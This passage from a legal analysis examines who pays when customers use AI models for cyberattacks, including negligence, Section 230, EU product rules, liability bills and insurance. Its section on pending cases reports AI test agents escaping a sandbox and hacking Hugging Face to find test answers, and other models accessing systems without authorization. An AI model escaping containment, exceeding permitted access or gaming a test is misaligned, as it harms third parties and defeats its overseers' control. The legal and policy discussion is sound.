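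The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court for central Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that could matter to a provider whose model runs inside a deployer's product.

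Conway's order allowed the case to continue but didn't decide whether the app was defective or whether any defect caused the death. Conway also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, and this one won't be appealed because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. OpenAI is still arguing in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT is not a product.

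Conway's distinction helps the hospital in one respect, because a filter is part of a system's design and the hospital would be objecting to how the provider built it, not to the ideas the model expressed. In many states, though, a plaintiff alleging a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The hospital's alternative would be the $2 million upgrade, and the court would compare its costs and benefits much as it would in a negligence case. Some states also ask whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is a poor fit for a hacking victim, because the consumer is the attacker and the product did what he wanted.

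Product liability would probably add little to a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan criticizes its focus on consumers' interests and lists private access to models among the areas where its scope is limited. Product liability also would not solve the problem of financial loss, because people can usually recover only for injury or damage to other property.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is why people generally can't sue a social network over what its users post. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

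This defense is harder to apply to generated output because the provider's own model wrote it. The hospital would argue that the provider was at least partly responsible for creating the malware, and so was not passing on someone else's information. The provider would answer that the customer decided what to write and that the model only recombined patterns from other people's text. Courts have often asked whether a service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, the defense is weak if the customer typed one sentence and the model returned a working control server, but stronger if the customer pasted in finished malware and the model corrected a typo.

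The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In February 2023, during argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not protect AI-generated text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Neither view binds a court, but together they make Section 230 an unreliable defense for a provider. Character Technologies didn't base its motion to dismiss the *Garcia* case on it.

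A reseller may be better protected than the company that built the model. If the hospital sued AWS over malware that Claude wrote, AWS could argue that the information came from another company's system. A provider might also have a better defense against a claim that it failed to ban an account than against a claim about code its model wrote. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to claims that a dating app had failed to stop a man's former partner from impersonating him with fake profiles. The comparison is imperfect because the former partner wrote the profiles himself rather than having the app generate them.

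Some defendants rely on the First Amendment instead. The widow in the Florida State University litigation has argued in court that it does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. US courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes, such as when a professor publishes encryption software. Privately delivering a program to a criminal who uses it to lock a hospital's files is much further from the exchange of ideas.

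### Criminal liability

Prosecutors can charge the customer in the usual way, since using AI doesn't make a crime any less serious. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that to convict the provider of aiding and abetting, they would need to show that it acted to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. It would not be enough to show that the provider's model helped, or that the provider knew some customers misuse a general-purpose tool.

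Two earlier prosecutions show the difference between helping customers hide illegal activity and giving them ordinary service. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads site, removed explicit language from prostitution ads before publishing them and coached advertisers on how to get past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx delivered packages for online pharmacies that prosecutors said were illegal. According to the indictment, it continued after repeated warnings from federal agencies, but it treated these pharmacies like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intent.

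The provider in the invented case resembles FedEx because it sold the attacker the same access it sold everyone else and tried to block malware. It would look more like Backpage if a salesperson had advised the customer to describe the control server as an office tool so that the classifier would let it through, or if, because the account was profitable, the company had relaxed its safeguards for a customer it knew was a criminal.

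When the prosecution has to prove knowledge, courts can treat wilful blindness as equivalent to it. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding facts that would show one's conduct to be unlawful. Suppose an employee tells a manager that an account is almost certainly attacking hospitals, and the manager orders the team to stop reading the flags on that account so that nobody can confirm this. That manager could hardly plead ignorance. A policy of discarding all customers' traffic is different, because businesses have ordinary reasons to want confidentiality. Prosecutors would have to show that the provider adopted the policy to avoid finding out about crimes.

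Even then, wilful blindness establishes only knowledge, and aiding and abetting also requires purpose. It would matter more for an offense that requires only knowledge or recklessness. An article in Just Security discusses a California woman convicted of murder after her dogs killed a neighbor. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. A provider might face comparable charges if it ignored specific, credible warnings about imminent harm and somebody died. The article nevertheless rates the current risk for developers as low. It also cites Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, who said in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse.

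The hospital might sue for aiding and abetting as a civil wrong, but it would meet a similar obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It was interpreting an antiterrorism statute, but it drew on general principles of tort law, so a provider would cite the decision.

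### The European Union

If the hospital were in the EU, its lawyers would look at the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though substantially modifying one can bring it under the new rules. Lawyers may argue about whether a model released in September 2026 became a new product when its provider retrained it the following spring.

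The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas US courts are divided on the question. It also covers related digital services that a product needs in order to work. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

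The hospital has no claim under these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognized harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The rules exclude property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. The hospital is a legal person, its servers and patient records are used for professional purposes, and its lost income is a purely financial loss.

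Other people affected by the same attack might have a better chance of compensation. A patient whose condition worsened because the attack delayed an operation could claim for the injury. If an insurer had already compensated that patient, it could take over the claim. If the malware destroyed family photographs on a nurse's personal laptop, which was connected to the hospital's network, the nurse could claim for the lost data.

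These claimants would have some advantages over American claimants. If they make a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the provider refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer owes an injured person the same amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, so the attacker's crime would not reduce the patient's compensation.

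It is still uncertain whether a weak cyber filter is a defect. Courts have to consider a product's foreseeable uses, and the drafters may not have been thinking of customers who deliberately use one to attack others. The provider could also argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness given the state of scientific knowledge, a defense that member states may restrict. No court has ruled on either point under the new directive.

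The hospital itself would have to sue under national tort law, which varies. French courts fairly readily compensate financial loss caused by someone's fault. German courts usually require damage to a protected interest, such as health or property, so a German hospital would face much the same problem as an American one.

### Why the provider's contract does not bind the hospital

A provider's terms typically forbid malware, limit how much the provider owes its customer, and make the customer cover certain claims by others. But a contract generally binds only the people who make it, and the hospital never agreed to these terms, so the provider can't use a limit that the attacker accepted to reduce the hospital's $20 million claim. In the EU, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

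The contract does affect who ultimately pays. An attacker's promise to cover the provider's losses is worth only what the attacker can pay. A deployer is much more likely to have assets and insurance. If the attack came through the deployer's coding assistant, the provider might compensate the hospital and then recover the money from the deployer under their agreement.

The hospital usually can't enforce the ban on malware either, because the customer made that promise to the provider. But it can use the terms as evidence that the provider foresaw this kind of misuse. It should also check its own contracts. Many hospitals buy AI services, and one with an account with the same provider might have accepted a limit on damages or agreed to arbitrate disputes. The wording would determine whether those terms covered an attack by an unrelated customer.

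### Where the pending cases stand

The government lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern harm linked to people who used ChatGPT, or attacks by OpenAI's own agents. None appears to be based on a customer's use of a model for hacking.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some also want limits on self-improving models. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI says it has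 built industry-leading protections for young users.

Florida sued earlier, on June 1, and its complaint is closer to the hospital's. Its legal theories include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, as well as deceptive practices, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026). On September 28 Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling on that request has been reported.

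Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation, which they opened after reading the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The investigation is separate from the state's civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. To convict OpenAI as an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that it acted with the purpose of aiding the crime.

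#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

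Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, alleging that it violated a California law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hugging Face instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

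California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

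These cases differ from the hospital's mainly because nobody outside OpenAI directed the attack. OpenAI chose the test, ran the agents and controlled the environment they escaped from, so it can't blame a criminal customer, who is the obvious person to blame in the hospital's case. The California law on autonomous AI would help the hospital very little, because the provider would blame a human being, and the law still lets a defendant dispute causation and point to other people's fault.

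The hacking laws also apply differently to a customer's misuse of a model than to a company's own agents escaping. Shortly after the Hugging Face attack, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a case involving an AI agent. According to Techdirt, the court held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the accessing, which leaves courts to work out which person. It is fairly clearly the customer when a customer sends a model into a hospital's network. If a company's own agents break out of a test, the company is the natural candidate, but a prosecutor or claimant still has to prove what it knew. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

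In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether such incidents could expose a company to liability under the federal hacking law. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains legally unsettled.

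California's claims about deception could matter more to ordinary misuse than its hacking claims. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of those escapes. If a court finds that this gap misled the public, a provider that advertises its cyber classifiers while privately knowing that customers routinely get past them could face the same accusation. A state could bring that claim without proving that working safeguards would have stopped any particular attack. But the penalties would go to the state, and the hospital would still have to bring its own case.

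The suit also gives providers conflicting incentives. Ramakrishnan warns that potential liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since whatever they find may end up in a complaint. Bonta's complaint does draw on what OpenAI told investigators, but it also treats OpenAI's silence about the other incidents as part of the wrong, so a provider that already knows about a problem may be safer disclosing it. A provider that never investigated is the least exposed to both kinds of claim, unless a court decides that a reasonable provider would have investigated.

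## Proposals to change who pays

Under existing law, the hospital in the previous section must show that the provider owed it a duty, was careless, and caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. Lawmakers and legal scholars have proposed loosening each of these requirements, or in some cases tightening them. Many recent proposals respond to the Hugging Face attack, which no customer directed, and some would do little to help victims of criminal customers.

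### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever carries out an activity pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. US courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that stay dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs among them because its safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Under Porcaro's proposal, a court might hold the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for the harm. If the attacker had disappeared, the hospital could then collect its whole $20 million from the provider.

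Courts may not go that far without new legislation. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm, and the hospital mostly lost money. Courts also tend to exempt activities in common use, a description that fits asking a chatbot for code much better than training a frontier model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

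It's also unclear whether the doctrine covers a customer's crime. In 1978 Alaska's supreme court held the companies responsible for an explosives store strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings after thieves blew up the store to hide their theft. But in 1985 a federal appeals court refused to treat the marketing of handguns as ultrahazardous, because the danger came from what buyers did with the guns. An API provider falls somewhere between the two, because it runs the model on servers it controls or rents while the attacker is using the model.

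The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill written for US states, declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the "absence of human control", so a developer could not avoid paying by blaming a criminal customer. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and it exempts deployers, resellers and users from this new liability. It also cancels any contract term that makes one of them pay the developer's damages, so the provider could no longer recover the money from the company behind the coding assistant.

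The bill applies only to catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months. The hospital's loss is far too small to meet the property damage threshold. Even 51 such attacks in a year, costing $1.02 billion, might not qualify, because income lost from canceled procedures isn't property damage. The hospital could argue that it is critical infrastructure, but the drafters probably didn't mean to include a locked billing system at one hospital.

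*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, proposes that criminal and civil law treat whatever a model does as if the company deploying it had done it. In the comments, its author explains that if a user asks Claude to commit a crime and Claude does so, both the user and Anthropic should be liable, unless Claude could not have realized it was a crime. Anthropic would therefore be liable if Claude wrote ransomware for a user who openly asked for it, but perhaps not if Claude built a control server that the user had described as an office tool. Commenters objected that companies are rarely prosecuted for one employee's misconduct, and that fines on a company achieve little that civil damages don't.

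In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) starts from a similar idea but reaches a result less useful to the hospital. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much as a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had promised. If a criminal sends an AI agent into a hospital's network, the criminal would be the first party liable under this principle, and the hospital can already sue the criminal.

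### Fault with a defined standard

Other proposals still require fault but spell out what a careful company has to do. The Barnes & Thornburg alert *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were also seeking a duty of care, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

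Such a duty would probably cover misuse by customers, since providers publish reports about customers who hack. That would help the hospital establish duty, the weakest part of its case. The hospital would still have to prove breach and causation, and the law would have to make clear whether purely financial losses count. A more specific standard would also help it prove breach. If the standard required providers to review any ransomware flag within 24 hours, a provider that took 17 days would have broken it, and nobody would need to estimate the probability of an attack.

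The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, combines fault-based liability with product liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, private claimants and attorneys general could sue developers over defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill treats developers and deployers separately and covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, so the hospital might fare better under it than under the EU's Product Liability Directive. But as with any design claim, the hospital would have to persuade a court that a weak cyber filter is a defect.

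In 2022 the European Commission proposed its own fault-based rules, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for claimants to prove that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, amid renewed calls for legislation. The directive would have made proof easier for a German hospital, but it left national courts to decide which losses to compensate, so it would not have solved the problem of financial loss.

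### Protection from suit and broad immunity

A safe harbor protects companies from some lawsuits if they meet a condition. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies sued for carelessness over a data breach a defense if their security programs reasonably conformed to a recognized standard. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 but not passed, would have extended the idea to AI. Private bodies approved by the state could have certified developers, who would then have had more protection in suits over injury or property damage. If the bill had covered the hospital's case, the provider could have produced its certificate, and the hospital would have found it much harder to prove carelessness.

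VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a weaker condition in a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, which offered developers protection if they disclosed, among other things, how they evaluated their models. The bill did not require an outside audit, and it mainly covered mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals rely on AI, so it has little bearing on a ransomware attack.

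The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also meet the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by EU safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. State senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026.

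The Illinois protection depends on how the developer behaved, not on who misused the model, so it would presumably cover an attack by a customer. It would also protect a developer that was careless but not reckless. Leaving a flag unread for 17 days might well be negligent, but a victim would have to show that the provider consciously ignored a serious risk. The best argument for such a rule is that a company can plan for a published requirement more easily than for an unpredictable jury. But that argument supports a safe harbor with a demanding condition at least as well as it supports this one. Publishing a protocol takes little effort and doesn't show that its safeguards work.

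### Clauses written for rogue models

US representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but probably not the hospital's case, because there the model did what its user intended. A lawyer for the hospital could reply that the developer didn't intend it, but then "unintended" would exclude almost nothing.

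The distinction could produce odd results. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to encrypt one hospital's files, and the agent spreads to a second hospital by itself. The second hospital could sue the developer under the clause, but the first might have to rely on ordinary negligence, even though the same weak safeguard allowed both attacks.

The draft would also impose civil penalties on companies that break its safety rules, and states could adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Penalties could deter a provider from neglecting its cyber safeguards, but they wouldn't compensate the hospital.

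Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A focus on agents could cover cases where a customer directs the agent, but it fits badly where the model only wrote malware that the attacker ran elsewhere. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on October 7, the same day as Trahan's draft (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

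The proposal that most clearly covers misuse by customers came from a bipartisan group of senators on September 30. They called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when those systems are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would change little for users, since hacking a hospital, for example, is already a crime. The effect on makers would depend on the state of mind prosecutors had to prove. An offense that required only recklessness would go well beyond the current law on aiding and abetting.

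### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Supporters of provider liability often argue that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. The forum post on no-fault liability relies on a version of this idea. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, says that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

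| Party | What it can do | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Train refusals; run classifiers; look for patterns across accounts; ban attackers | One upgrade protects many potential victims, but it blocks some honest work and misses whatever attackers do elsewhere |
| Deployer | Check who its users are; limit what its product returns | Often cheap for a narrow product, but a small company can't test or retrain the underlying model |
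| User | Honest users can protect API keys and supervise agents; an attacker can simply refrain | Cheap for honest users; the threat of damages hardly deters an attacker who expects to escape |
| Victim | Patch flaws; keep backups; separate critical systems from the rest of the network | Every organization has to pay separately, but these measures work against attacks made with any tool |

Suppose 1,000 hospitals could each spend $50,000 a year on patching and backups, for a total of $50 million. If attacks from every source cost these hospitals $200 million a year and these measures would prevent half of that, they would save $100 million. The provider's filter would cost $6 million, including $4 million in time that its users would lose to blocked requests, and would save only $5 million. On these figures, only the patching and backups are worth buying.

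The provider can therefore stop some attacks at less cost than anyone else, but it is poorly placed to stop others. Its advantage is greatest where an attacker needs something only its model can do, or where misuse shows up only across many accounts. It is weakest where the attacker used the model for a few ordinary scripts and got in through a flaw the hospital had known about for a year. Courts can take these differences into account if the rule lets them divide the loss according to fault instead of always charging the provider. The Future of Life Institute's bill divides responsibility among developers but doesn't mention carelessness by the victim.

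Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that making the provider pay could also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A provider that pays for a deployer's mistakes has a reason to sell a finished coding assistant itself, so that it controls the accounts and can see what users are doing. That might make attacks easier to detect but harm the deployers that the exemptions are meant to protect.

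### Tests and records as evidence

VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies will face countless court fights, with "a historic paper trail to tap". A provider's own tests could be the most damaging part of that trail. If an internal memo showed that a filter missed 40 percent of requests for ransomware, the hospital's lawyers would show it to the jury. A provider that never ran the test would have no memo to hand over, which is the disincentive to testing that Ramakrishnan warned about.

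A commenter on the forum post sees a major advantage in no-fault liability: because the provider pays regardless of what it knew, finding a weakness doesn't increase what it owes, and fixing the weakness reduces it. This is right about ordinary compensation, but punitive damages and criminal charges would still depend on what the provider knew, so it would still have some incentive to stay ignorant. No-fault liability also doesn't give a provider any reason to keep logs, because the hospital would still have to prove which model wrote the malware.

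Under negligence law, failing to test can itself be careless. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document how they control risks, because jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behavior as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. A company without records would have little evidence to counter that inference. US evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so a provider can strengthen its filter without admitting that the old one was bad.

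These proposals work best for tests that everyone expects a provider to run. They do much less to encourage new kinds of tests that no court or competitor has thought of, though such tests might find the most serious weaknesses. To encourage those, lawmakers would have to require testing directly or let outsiders do it.

### Open-weight models and blocked work

Attackers who find hosted models too restrictive can move to open-weight ones. The Future of Life Institute's bill tries to close this gap by making a developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. They can prevent harm only before release, by testing the model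 or keeping it private. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) similarly criticizes safety proposals in general for often assuming that one company controls distribution and everything downstream.

The five-year rule would probably discourage some releases by American companies with assets to lose. But a court would find it much harder to collect from a foreign developer with no property in the United States, and weights already published would remain available. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever runs the open model would pay instead. This works for a business that runs one on a rented server, but the criminal who attacked the hospital is no easier to find if he ran the model himself.

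Displacement weakens the case for liability but does not defeat it. In the earlier example, it halved the benefit of the better filter. The effect should be smaller when the hosted model is much more capable than the open ones, so liability probably does the most good for a provider's newest and strongest models. As open models catch up, the same rule would prevent fewer attacks but still burden honest users.

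Strict liability could also lead a provider to install a filter that costs more than it saves, if the provider doesn't bear the cost of users' lost time. The better filter would save the provider $5 million a year in expected damages. If the provider paid only the $2 million for the upgrade, it would install the filter, even though the total cost, including users' lost time, is $6 million. Displacement makes this worse because the provider avoids liability when an attack moves to another company's model, even though the victim is still harmed.

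One reply is that customers who are blocked too often will leave. If their departure cost the provider more than $3 million in profit, it would no longer gain by installing the filter. The threat of leaving is weaker if every competitor faces the same liability and blocks the same work. Vetted access helps more, but a provider may stop offering it unless it knows it won't automatically have to pay for whatever a vetted customer does.

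### Losses too large to pay, and insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a provider with $50 billion in assets faces a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that would cost $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, but the provider can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected cost is only $50 million a year. It would refuse to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society five times that amount in expected losses.

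Compulsory insurance is a common response, and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed it for AI in 2024, together with strict liability. An insurer would charge more for riskier models, so the provider would pay something for the risk every year, not only after a disaster. US nuclear reactor operators already have to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. For larger losses, they all contribute after an accident to a shared pool of about $16 billion. An equivalent scheme for AI would easily pay the hospital's $20 million if it covered crimes by customers and the hospital could establish liability.

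Strict liability would not solve the problem of the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns of failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. If that's true, most developers couldn't absorb them either, and much of the damage would go unpaid. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophic. If the weakness that exposed the hospital could equally have exposed a power grid, the provider would pay for part of that risk now, while it still has the money. But courts would need a credible estimate of the harm from a disaster that didn't happen, which would be difficult for a jury to make.

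Private insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI while selling some new cover for it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said that figure was too high. Even $300 million would not cover the $500 million attack in the earlier example.

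Specialist insurers have done the opposite. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover customers who are sued because an AI product performed worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, audits AI agents against its own standard and insures those that pass. These products are mostly designed for businesses that deploy AI, and they are better suited to covering errors than crimes by a provider's customers.

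The hospital would probably claim first on its own cyber insurance, which often covers ransomware. Its insurer could then sue the provider in the hospital's place, and might be a stronger opponent because it can collect evidence from many similar attacks. Some victims would have no such cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its standard cyber policies to exclude the most disruptive state-backed attacks.

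### How each rule would use a safeguard test

An independent test of the provider's safeguards would be worth something under most of these rules, but for different reasons.

| Rule | Use of a good result | Use of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No defense against the victim; helps the provider estimate and reduce its future bills | The victim doesn't need it to prove carelessness |
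| Fault with a defined standard | Evidence that the provider took reasonable care | Evidence of a weakness that the provider knew about or should have found |
| Protection for meeting an audited standard | Qualifies the provider for protection | The provider loses protection until it fixes the problem |
| Immunity on the Illinois model | Not needed if the provider has published the required documents | Possible evidence of recklessness if the provider ignored it |
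| Compulsory insurance | Lower premiums or more cover | Higher premiums, or a demand for repairs before the insurer renews the policy |

If a filter has to block 95 percent of harmful requests to qualify for legal protection, a provider gains nothing in court by raising its score from 96 to 99 percent, although this would cut the number of harmful requests that get through by three-quarters. An insurer could instead lower the premium for each improvement, but it would first need to know how closely test scores predict real losses, and insurers have few past claims for attacks by a provider's customers on other organizations.

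## What providers must test and report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 currently require providers of the most capable AI models to assess those models and report on the results. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Of the four laws, only the EU's explicitly requires providers to test their models by attacking them, and none sets a minimum score for safeguards. The state laws would not require providers to report most hacking by customers, including the hospital attack described in earlier sections.

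### Publishing a plan, following it and reaching a standard

Most of these laws rely on a safety framework, a document in which a provider describes how it will identify and control severe risks from its models. A law can require a provider to publish its framework, to follow it, or to reach a measured level of safety.

Suppose a provider's framework promises "appropriate steps" against customers who use its model for cyberattacks. The provider meets a duty to publish the framework by posting it online. A duty to follow it would also be hard to break, because almost any step could count as appropriate. A promise to read every ransomware flag within 24 hours is much easier to enforce, because a regulator can check it against the log.

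Neither duty ensures that the safeguards work. A reviewer might read every flag on time while the filter fails to flag 40 percent of requests for ransomware. To address this, a law would have to require a measured level of robustness, such as blocking at least 95 percent of harmful requests in a test the regulator has approved. A provider whose filter blocked only 60 percent would then break the law even if it had followed its own plan.

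Requiring providers to follow their own plans also encourages them to write vague ones. A provider that promises to review flags within 24 hours risks a fine whenever it is late, while a competitor that promises only "appropriate steps" can take a month.

### The European Union

The main European rules are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which has applied since August 2, 2025. It covers general-purpose models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of these models must also notify the European Commission, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

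Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify how hard the testers must try or what result is good enough.

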